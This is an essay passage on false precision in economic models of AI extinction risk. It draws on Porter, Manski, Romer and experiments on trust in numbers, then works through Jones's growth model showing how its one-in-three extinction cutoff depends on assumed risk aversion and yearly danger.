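# False precision and the authority of economic models in debates about AI risk

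## What is false precision, and how can a model carry more authority than it has earned?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used a mathematical model to ask when a society should press on with artificial intelligence (AI) that speeds up economic growth but might wipe out humanity. Under one set of assumptions, the best choice in the model is to press on until the total chance of extinction reaches about 1 in 3.

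False precision means stating a result more exactly than the evidence and assumptions behind it allow. A simple example is someone who paces out a field, counts 212 steps and reports a length of 161.12 metres. A figure can also be falsely precise without decimals. An estimate of "1 in 3" would mislead if equally reasonable assumptions gave 1 in 100 and the reader saw only the first figure.

Error, unlike false precision, is the distance between a figure and the truth. A forecaster who expects growth of 2 to 4 per cent and then sees 5 has made an error without claiming to know the exact figure, while a falsely precise forecast can turn out right by luck. Uncertainty is a state of knowledge, and nobody is at fault for being uncertain. The econometrician Charles Manski (2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. Statistical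 imprecision shrinks as the sample grows, but identification problems remain however large the sample gets, because the data fit several explanations equally well. Estimates of the risk of human extinction have no sample to draw on.

A rough number is an honest approximation if it is labelled as rough. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Jones teaches, describes the beginnings of the AI paper as "back-of-the-envelope math". That is a fair label, and anyone who uses it is claiming little for the result. The trouble starts when somebody repeats the number without the label.

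### The terms in the models

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10 per cent chance of £1,000 and a 90 per cent chance of nothing has an expected value of £100. In arguments about AI, the probability may be someone's p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

The decision-maker in the model is usually a social planner, imagined as choosing for everyone to maximise total welfare. Suppose one policy gives ten people 5 units of welfare each, 50 in all, and another gives nine of them 6 units and the tenth nothing, 54 in all. A planner who simply adds up welfare will choose the second policy and leave the tenth person with nothing. Economists have to decide how the planner counts welfare, and Manski describes the usual choice as based partly on conjecture about a society's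 values, partly on study of what people prefer and partly on a wish to keep the algebra manageable. Economists have also commonly assumed that the planner knows enough to find the best action, which is a strong assumption for decisions about AI.

Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The standard formula values consumption c at c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or at the logarithm of c when γ = 1, which is called "log utility". The planner has log utility in the simpler of the two models that Jones presented at Markus' Academy (2023), an online lecture series. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same welfare, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year adds as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. At γ = 2, the first doubling adds as much welfare as all later growth, even if consumption went to infinity. A modeller who moves γ from 1 to 2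 therefore changes the value of limitless growth, and there is no experiment with limitless growth to show which γ is right.

A model of extinction also needs a figure for how much being alive is worth compared with being richer. One common source is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. We can't infer from this that any of them would accept death in exchange for $10 million, or how much they would pay to avoid a one-in-three chance of dying.

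Together, these pieces give an extinction-risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which a given model still recommends using or launching the AI. In a toy version, suppose extinction counts as 0, life at today's income as 5 units and life with AI as 6. Using the AI is worth the risk as long as the chance of survival times 6 is more than 5, so the cutoff is one in six, about 17 per cent. If life today is instead worth 9 units and life with AI 10, the cutoff falls to 10 per cent. Changing a model's assumptions, one by one or together, to see how far the result moves is called sensitivity analysis. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so checking it is little help in deciding how far to trust the answer.

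### Numbers as a defence against distrust

The historian Theodore Porter gave the best-known account of why institutions rely on numbers in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), and summarised it in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). He argues that people tolerate a secure elite deciding by judgement, but an agency or profession that outsiders distrust has to bind itself to published rules and point to the calculation. Porter calls trust that rests on following fixed rules, instead of on personal judgement, "mechanical objectivity".

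His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and canals. From 1936 the law required the Corps to find that benefits exceeded costs before any flood-control project could go ahead. Electricity companies regarded public dams as creeping socialism, and railways did not want to compete with subsidised waterways, so both sent people to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. They rarely won, but the Corps had to spell out its methods and lost some of its discretion. The conflict was worse on the Kings River in California, where the Corps and the rival Bureau of Reclamation measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers about which of them should build a large dam. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Quarrels like this one led to uniform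 methods and a growing demand for academic economists to apply them.

Critics on the left call cost-benefit analysis technocracy. Porter partly agrees, but he describes the economists' position as "power grounded in a presumption of impotence", because others let them take part in the decision on the assumption that they follow rules and add nothing of their own. Numbers can also restrain arbitrary power and help the weak as well as the strong. An agency can use a rule to dismiss objectors, but the objectors can hold the agency to the same rule. A railway with no allies on the committee could still ask where the interest rate came from.

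If Porter is right, estimates of AI risk should multiply where people least trust the decision-makers. Rival bodies should bring their own methods, and opponents should attack the inputs before they object to calculating at all. But his story fits AI risk badly in one respect, because the Corps's enemies could catch it breaking its own rulebook, whereas economists have no rulebook for choosing γ or the yearly chance of extinction. A growth model of AI risk can therefore look like mechanical objectivity while its author keeps nearly all the discretion that the Corps's rules were meant to remove.

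### What nobody measured

Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, tried to run the Vietnam War by statistics. In a 1971 speech to a marketing conference, the social researcher Daniel Yankelovich coined the term "McNamara fallacy" for basing decisions on what is easily measured and treating what is not measured as unimportant. He described four steps. First, people measure what is easy to measure, which he thought fine as far as it went. Second, they disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number. Third, they assume that what can't be easily measured isn't very important. Fourth, they say it doesn't exist.

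The usual example of false precision is the body count, the tally of enemy dead used to measure progress in Vietnam, a war without a front line. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded there, and 64 per cent completed it. Of those who answered, 61 per cent called the counts "often inflated", according to Frank Jones of the US Army War College in *Post-War Truth Telling*. Only 2 per cent considered them a valid measure of progress, Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger write in MIT Technology Review's *The Dictatorship of Data*.

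Jon Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, thinks this familiar story is mostly wrong. American headquarters collected more than 180 metrics, so it was not fixated on one, and its totals for enemy dead were probably off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent, though Defense Department officials thought a cut of 30 per cent was needed. The damage happened in the field, where officers on short tours knew their superiors would grade them by the body count. One operation reported 10,899 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, or about one weapon for every fifteen bodies. Headquarters made a different mistake. It based its strategy on comparing enemy losses with the losses North Vietnam could replace and was willing to bear, and it badly underestimated how much North Vietnam was willing to bear.

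Askonas's correction makes the case more useful for thinking about AI. The Americans could measure one side of the comparison tolerably well but had to guess the other, and the measurement did not improve the guess. Economists likewise measure growth fairly well, but a yearly probability of extinction is Yankelovich's second step, a number given to something that nobody can measure. Other losses that people fear from AI, such as losing control over their own government, may be left out of the model entirely. Askonas's point about the officers also applies, because companies would have every reason to tune the model if a regulator made its risk figure the pass mark for launching a system.

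Late in life, McNamara admitted that many of the statistics were misleading, but he still held that "things you can count, you ought to count", as MIT Technology Review reports. That is a decent answer to anyone who would rather not count, but it doesn't help with things that can't be counted.

### When words slip away from the equations

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, the economist Paul Romer (2015) criticized his own field for "mathiness", his word for mathematics only loosely tied to the verbal claims it is said to support. For contrast, he points to Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory, where the word "capital" matches a variable in the equations, a line in the national accounts and machines anyone can look at. His example of mathiness is a 2010 article by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, who added a new input to production called "location", which has no unit of measurement.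 They assert that a country's supply of location is proportional to its number of residents, and Romer asks whether one more 70-year-old retiree then adds as much location as one more 5-year-old. The equations can't be used to settle this, because "location" refers to nothing a person could observe.

Romer proposes that this happens through a market for lemons, as with used cars when buyers can't tell good from bad. Checking whether a paper's words match its symbols is slow. Readers who have wasted their time too often stop checking, authors then stop being careful, and loose mathematics passes for the careful kind. Romer compares presenting a model to a card trick: "There is no intent to deceive because no one takes it seriously." But a policy adviser who sees the same model outside the seminar may well take it seriously.

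Romer's test applies easily to models of AI. In a growth model, "AI" may mean only a faster rise in total factor productivity, the output growth that more labour or capital does not explain, and "existential risk" may mean only a constant probability per year. A paper that states these definitions plainly can pass the test. It goes wrong if it moves from "a planner with log utility and these parameters would accept this risk" to "society should accept this risk", because no equation in the model supports the second claim.

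Romer's charge has two weaknesses. Identifying mathiness takes judgement, and economists disagree about it. When Romer asked Brad DeLong why he had not joined in faulting the theory in Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's work on wealth, DeLong replied in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* that the mathiness lay with the critics Romer was following. Romer also allowed, in his blog post *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, that bad growth theory may do little direct harm, because governments rarely change policies that affect long-run growth. That was reasonable in 2015, but a growth model that bears on whether to stop AI development is much closer to a policy decision.

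### The demand for a single figure

Manski objects to the assumptions themselves, even where words and symbols match perfectly. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) starts from the premise that assumptions and data together produce conclusions. If the data are fixed, a stronger conclusion requires stronger assumptions, and the stronger they are, the less anyone should believe them. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Analysts make strong assumptions anyway because journals reward striking findings and clients want one number. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, that when an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a likely range, Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

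In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, told the Speaker of the House that the health care legislation would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In its twenty-five-page letter, the office expressed no uncertainty about that figure, though it would give only a broad range for the following decade. Newspapers printed the $138 billion as fact. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, responded that the law would raise deficits by $562 billion, and he gave no range either. Manski calls the CBO's score a "conventional certitude", meaning a claim accepted as true without being shown to be, and calls the two conflicting figures "dueling certitudes".

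In the 1990s, a study from the research organisation RAND found that cutting US cocaine consumption by 1 per cent would take $783 million in extra spending if the government worked in the producing countries, but only $34 million if it paid for treatment. A rival study from the Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of interdiction near the source at a few tens of millions. The White House drug policy director cited the RAND study in Congress to argue for treatment, and a subcommittee chairman used the rival study to argue for interdiction. This looks a lot like symbolic use of evidence, which means citing research to justify a decision already made or to look competent, rather than to help make the decision. A National Research Council committee under Manski examined both studies and concluded that neither was a persuasive basis for policy.

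Charles Manski recommends reporting results in layers. He and Daniel Nagin used records of young offenders in Utah to ask whether confinement leads to more reoffending than treatment outside an institution. Without any assumption about how judges choose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. The same data implied that confinement increases reoffending if judges sentence to minimise it, but reduces reoffending if judges confine only the higher-risk offenders. Reporting all three results shows readers that the answer depends on how judges choose sentences, while reporting only one of the last two would mislead them, however good the statistics.

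Applied to AI, Manski's typology covers modellers who reach contradictory cutoffs by valid reasoning, and newspapers that print one of them. It also covers what he calls wishful extrapolation, such as inferring what everybody would accept for the species from what people pay to avoid a tiny risk of their own death. In *The lure of incredible certitude*, Manski (2020) reviewed the excuses for such certitude: that the public can't cope with uncertainty, that a single figure makes deciding easier, and that it gives people something to coordinate on. He found that they hold in a few limited settings at most.

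### Where the accounts conflict

Manski would have the CBO publish a low and a high score instead of a single figure. But somebody would then have to pick a point between them, and in Porter's history distrustful opponents set out to remove that kind of discretion. Congress may want one number more because each party suspects what the other would do with a range than because its members can't handle one. This might also explain why Washington resists ranges that Britain accepts, which puzzled Manski. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts with probabilities since 1996, and British ministries have to give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of a bill. Porter thinks that European elites long had enough credibility of their own to do without a show of impersonality, and American experts did not. This explanation is a guess about two capitals, but it implies that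 ranges for AI risk will be hardest to introduce where trust is lowest.

Romer's remedy conflicts with Yankelovich's warning. Romer wants every word in a theory tied to something observable. A modeller who applies this strictly to AI drops whatever has no unit, which begins the slide Yankelovich warned about. If the modeller keeps the unmeasured thing and invents a number for it, Romer's complaint applies again. Manski sides with McNamara in one respect, holding that qualitative discussion cannot weigh trade-offs rigorously. He would represent the unmeasured thing as a wide interval, sometimes so wide that the model yields no recommendation.

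They also attribute the authority to different people. Porter describes people in weak positions who calculate because nobody would take their word, whereas Romer describes eminent theorists whose readers have stopped checking their work. A Stanford professor writing in a leading journal looks more like Romer's case, and an official who needs cover for an unpopular decision about AI looks more like Porter's, though both can use the same figure. The evidence on every side consists of selected examples from American agencies, one war, a few articles on growth and some contested forecasts. They all assume that a number or an equation makes people believe a claim more than they otherwise would, which only experiments can test.

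## Do equations and exact figures make readers believe more?

In *The nonsense math effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults to rate the quality of two research abstracts, one of which contained a meaningless equation. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that people in his new field sometimes used mathematics to make a paper look more impressive. He recruited the participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and all of them reported a postgraduate degree, usually a master's.

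Eriksson asked participants to rate two abstracts from well-cited papers, one on food-sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other on how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. He picked one abstract at random and added a sentence with an equation, presented as a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects". He had adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned sequential effects. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average, but the difference depended on what they had studied.

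| Field of degree | Participants | Average bonus for the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Individual answers had a standard deviation of 21 points, so an average effect of 4.7 is small. The largest bonus comes from only 31 people. The science group had 69 people, so its true figure could lie anywhere from about −6 to 3, and scientists may give a slight bonus too. Practice at reading research did not reduce the effect, since people who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100.

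Eriksson presumes that people without mathematical training find it hard to criticise an equation, but he did not test this, and the groups may differ in other ways. His categories also put economists together with literary scholars, so we can't tell how economists would react. He did not test Romer's complaint either, which is about readers who could check the mathematics but no longer do. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication in the fourteen years since.

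A well-known paper, *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014), reported that trivial graphs and formulas made people believe more strongly in a product. In the formula experiment, 57 people read about a hypothetical drug, and those who also saw its chemical formula expected it to work two hours longer, according to the radio station WRVO (2014). *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2017) reported four replications with 623 people in all, in which text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The replications tested only charts, so the claim about formulas still rests on those 57 people. Journals have retracted several of Wansink's papers for faults such as unreliable data, but *Blinded with science* was not among them, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic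 Retractions*.

Psychologists have similarly found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of behaviour made them more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. This effect also varies. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), undergraduates gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the added neuroscience.

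The evidence from scientists' own behaviour is mixed. Scholars cite papers with a lot of mathematical detail less often than papers with little, according to a 2012 study described in Scientific American's *Scientists They're Just Like Us! They Don't Like Equations Either*. But *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), which covers 8,624 papers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, found that reviewers gave higher contribution scores to papers with more equations and tables. Neither study was an experiment, and papers with more equations may simply have more content. Readers may also admire a mathematical paper without finishing it.

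### Exact numbers as a sign of confidence

An exact figure takes no training to read, so it might impress people whom an equation would put off. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in two experiments published in 2014. In the first, 187 undergraduates read other people's answers to ten questions and estimated how confident each person had been. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that the students judged people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" more confident than those who gave answers like "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of goods with help from an audience. They preferred advisers who suggested prices like $63 to those who suggested $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* calls the preference clear, but neither account gives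 its size.

Readers have some reason to trust an exact figure, since Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people who give more significant figures tend to be both more confident and more accurate. But this clue depends on a person having chosen the digits. Somebody who gives a distance as 2,611 miles has probably looked it up, whereas a growth model will produce as many decimal places as its author wants, however rough the inputs were.

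Exactness doesn't always help the speaker. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* suggests that people may take it as a sign of expertise unless they think it unwarranted. In the two experiments in *Context precision and social perception*, the impression a speaker made with an exact or a round number depended heavily on the setting. Oppenheimer also warned that specific claims are easier to get wrong, and that people may distrust a confident speaker who turns out to be mistaken. The risk of losing trust can't do much to keep estimates of extinction careful, because nobody will be able to check them against the outcome.

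### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

If exact figures win trust, giving a range might lose it. One of the excuses for certitude that Manski reviewed was that the public can't cope with uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020).

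In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a minimum and a maximum, 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, and a third group read only that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague warning. The difference between the single figure and the range could easily be due to chance.

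When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, they found that giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations but made no detectable difference to trust in the people who had produced it. A vague warning of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its producers by 0.21. The pattern was much the same for immigration, a contested subject, regardless of people's existing views on it. In a field test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 per cent. Those who also saw a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent considered the figure slightly less certain but trusted it just as much.

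In the third experiment, giving a range beside a central figure did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving a range without one lowered it by about half a point out of seven. If the Congressional Budget Office took Manski's advice and published a low and a high score, it might keep more trust by printing a central estimate too, although newspapers would then have a single number to quote. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made little difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide. Readers of AI forecasts may find this even harder to judge, so an author who gives a very wide range can't assume that they will notice how wide it is.

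Unemployment figures describe the present, but estimates of AI risk are about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing forecasts in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first asked 10,519 people in 12 countries about COVID-19 hospital care, and found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain an estimate of daily deaths, either for the past week or for the week ahead. The projection was 591 deaths a day, and some participants also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source, while a vague warning again reduced trust in the number. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less.

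AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers about the future of AI, concludes in its *Paper Summary* of the 2020 findings that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." That is a fair reading for official statistics, but applying it to extinction risk is a guess, because there is no sample from which to calculate a range.

All these experiments asked people how much they trusted a number, but people can say they trust a number without having to act on it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, instead measured whether people followed advice when they could earn a bonus for accuracy. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted sports results. After making a prediction, participants saw an adviser's forecast and, in most of the studies, chose which of the two to submit. Some saw only a best guess,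 such as 45 points in total, while others also read that there was a 75 per cent chance of a total between 30 and 60. Adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to follow the forecast.

The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, which the researchers made random for some participants. Stating a range is therefore honest only if the range has some basis. A modeller who puts an interval around a guessed probability of extinction may persuade more people than a colleague who gives the guess alone, even though both know equally little. This doesn't contradict the experiments on exact prices, since 45 is an exact figure with or without an interval. An exact figure inside a stated range may be most persuasive, but neither team varied both the exactness of the figure and the presence of a range.

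### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown members of the public different probabilities of AI catastrophe, or forecasts of AI's economic effects, and measured what they believed afterwards. The closest test is AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which compared arguments that AI is dangerous by how far they moved people's own estimates of the risk. The argument from expert opinion did worst, and arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best. This suggests that a p(doom) may do little to persuade people if it persuades mainly because an expert holds it, though an appeal to experts isn't the same thing as a number.

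*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey taken at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Beforehand, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40 to 60 per cent bracket. Afterwards, the median was 70 per cent among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match. The survey cannot isolate the effect of exact figures, because the audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and the event mixed arguments with whatever figures the speakers used. The audience was also unusually worried before the event, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent.

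Public reaction may depend less on whether people believe a probability than on what they think it means. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, but outsiders increasingly hear a safety alarm, as if an aircraft maker had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. This is a journalist's observation, but questions about trust would miss the problem it describes, because someone can fully accept the 10 per cent figure and still mistake a rough expression of ignorance for a measured failure rate.

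Belief may not lead to action either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Its authors work for campaigning and policy organisations and are making a case about strategy, but their argument is a reason not to assume that political pressure rises when someone's p(doom) does.

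### From a rating to a decision

The evidence that formalism persuades by itself is weak. Eriksson's result is the most direct support, but he found a small effect in one experiment, concentrated among people outside the sciences. His equation also had nothing to do with the abstracts, whereas the equations in a serious growth model are part of the argument, and a reader may be right to find the paper more convincing because of them. Readers also see the author's name, university and journal, and Eriksson points out that the prestige of authors and institutions is already known to sway judgements of research. A fair test would present the same claim about AI risk in words and as a derivation, each under a famous name and an unknown one.

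Wording alone can also give a study more weight than it deserves. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, found that statistical language that is vague about cause and effect can make a study seem better and more relevant to policy. An author could therefore overstate a result this way without using any equations.

Above all, rating an abstract in a survey differs from making a policy decision. Eriksson paid his participants 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and they lost nothing if they judged badly. An official considering rules for AI can consult advisers and may face opponents with their own economists, so an equation's advantage of a few points could disappear under questioning. The equation could also matter more than the survey suggests, because officials who have to defend a decision in public, like those in Porter's history, can cite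 a calculation to protect themselves without believing it. Asking people how much they trust a number would not reveal this, so experiments on officials need to measure what they choose as well as what they believe.

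## How did a growth model arrive at a one-in-three chance of extinction?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working-paper version of his article, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that society can switch on, run for as long as it likes and then switch off permanently. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and each year there is a probability δ (delta) that the AI kills everyone. Society chooses only how many years, T, to run it. If consumption per person starts at c₀, it reaches c₀ × exp(gT) if humanity survives, and the probability that humanity survives is exp(−δT).

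Jones simplifies the algebra by having all the growth and danger arrive at once. The planner picks T, then either everyone dies or everyone survives and lives at the new level of consumption forever. The lecture notes from Markus' Academy therefore describe T as how intensively society uses AI, and "years of use" as a way to picture it. Death counts as zero welfare, so the planner chooses the T that maximizes exp(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the welfare of a person who consumes c.

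### The price of one more year

Jones puts a dollar value on a year of life so that he can weigh it against growth. He starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Annual consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. He writes this ratio as v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where c is annual consumption, u(c) is the welfare from a year of life at that consumption, and u′(c) is the welfare that one more dollar adds.

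Suppose g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent. The first year of AI raises everybody's consumption by about $4,000 a year. It also brings a 1 per cent chance of losing lives worth $240,000 a year each, which is an expected loss of $2,400 a year. The planner goes ahead, and carries on for as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g. The stopping rule is therefore:

v(c) = g/δ

This rule does not depend on the size of the population or on the discount rate, which sets how much less the planner cares about later years. The gain and the loss fall on the same people and both last for ever, so a change in population or discount rate scales them equally. A planner who cares mostly about the next decade therefore makes the same choice as one who cares about the next million years.

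With these inputs g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years of consumption to ten. Under log utility, that value, v(c), equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. The logarithm must therefore reach 4, which requires consumption to grow about 55-fold (exp(4)). By comparison, US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 per cent growth a year, this takes 40 years and leaves the average American with about $2.2 million a year to spend. With a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so the chance of extinction is 33 per cent, or about one in three.

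The planner gains little from this gamble. On the scale where life today is worth 6, the survivors have 10, and a 67 per cent chance of 10 is worth 6.7, a rise of 12 per cent in expected welfare. Jones's equations also imply that the planner could stop the AI after 20 years, run a risk of 18 per cent and still keep more than three-quarters of the gain. Running the AI for 60 years, at a risk of 45 per cent, would be about as good as stopping at 20. The model has a definite best answer, a risk of 33 per cent, but it gives only weak reasons to prefer that to a risk half as large.

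### A smaller danger, a larger gamble

If δ is 2 per cent, the expected loss in the first year is $4,800 but the gain is still $4,000, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones writes that the two values of δ are "completely made up" illustrations and that the range of uncertainty surely includes both. The best choice in the first model can therefore be forty years of AI or none, and nobody knows enough about δ to say which.

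The equations for log utility make it easy to fill in the values between and below. Consumption has to rise until its logarithm equals g/δ − 6. Dividing by g gives the years of use, T = 1/δ − 6/g, and multiplying by δ gives δT = 1 − 6δ/g. The total risk that the planner accepts is therefore:

1 − exp(−(1 − 6δ/g))

This formula applies while δ is below one-sixth of g, or about 1.67 per cent in the table, where g stays at 10 per cent. Above that, the planner leaves the AI off. Jones worked out the rows for 1 and 2 per cent, and the others follow from his equations.

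| Danger per year (δ) | Years of use, log utility | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk accepted, log utility | Total risk accepted, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 7 | 1.9 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 940 | about 7 × 10⁴⁰ | 61% | 3% |

Under log utility, the planner accepts a larger total risk as the AI becomes safer. Halving the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise the chance that humanity eventually dies of AI from 33 to 50 per cent, because the planner would run the AI for 140 years instead of 40. As the yearly risk, δ, approaches zero, the total approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. Expected welfare also rises, from 6.7 to 9.9 when the yearly risk is halved, so the planner isn't making a mistake. But by the end of the 140 years each person is spending about $48 billion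 a year, and the result depends on the assumption that another doubling would please them as much as the first one did.

The formula depends only on the ratio of δ to g, so faster growth has the same effect as a smaller danger. Doubling g to 20 per cent also raises the accepted risk to 50 per cent, and cutting g to 6 per cent lowers the risk to zero.

Jones solves the model for each δ separately, as if the planner knew which one was true. A planner who thought 1 and 2 per cent equally likely would have to choose T before finding out. With log utility and the other inputs unchanged, the best choice is about seven and a half years, at a total risk of about 11 per cent. For this planner, running the AI for 40 years would be worse than never starting it. The one-in-three figure therefore depends on the planner being sure that the yearly danger is close to 1 per cent, and neither Jones nor anyone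 else claims to be sure of that.

### How fast the appetite for consumption fades

Risk aversion, γ, is the other input that changes the answer drastically. At γ = 2, with today's consumption as the unit, welfare is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which rises from 6 to 10 when consumption grows by only 57 per cent. The planner therefore stops after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4 per cent. At γ = 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, having accepted 2 per cent.

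Jones's table gives no values between γ = 1 and γ = 2, but most of the fall in accepted risk comes early in that range. His equations give 20 per cent at γ = 1.1 and 8 per cent at γ = 1.5. The one-in-three result therefore requires utility to be almost exactly logarithmic (γ = 1), and someone who considers log utility only a reasonable approximation has no reason to expect a figure near 33 per cent.

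The result for γ = 2 depends much less on δ. In the last column of the table, the accepted risk rises slightly as the AI becomes safer and then falls. Its highest value, for any combination of growth and danger, is about 5.4 per cent. Someone who accepts γ = 2 and the rest of the set-up can therefore conclude, without relying on the invented δ, that the planner would accept at most about a one-in-twenty chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later model, also finds very little tolerance of extinction risk once risk aversion exceeds 1.

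Economists have estimated γ many times without agreeing on a value. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour significant results that fit the theory. The corrected average was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Modellers most often use 10. At that value, Jones's planner would run the AI for less than seven months.

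Elminejad and colleagues warn against treating the average of 1 as support for log utility. Log utility also determines how readily people shift consumption from one year to another, and the evidence on that points to a different value. The estimates also come from ordinary savers and investors, whose consumption has never grown 55-fold in a lifetime.

Some of the spread in γ may reflect real differences between people. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person and so be more willing to gamble. Income matters too. With γ = 2, anyone who already consumes more than about $63,000 a year would want the AI off from the start, while poorer people would want to run it until they reached that level. The planner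 has a single γ, so the model can show that people would disagree but can't determine whose preference should count.

### The second model

Jones's second model removes the need to guess δ. The planner now faces a single decision, whether to adopt the AI, and the danger is a one-off probability that everybody dies at the moment of adoption. Jones works out the extinction-risk cutoff:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

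Readers can then compare the cutoff with their own p(doom). This model is also fairer to the alternative, because consumption grows by 2 per cent a year even without AI. People die at a rate of 1 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100, and the discount rate exceeds the birth rate by 1 percentage point. The planner adds up the discounted welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later.

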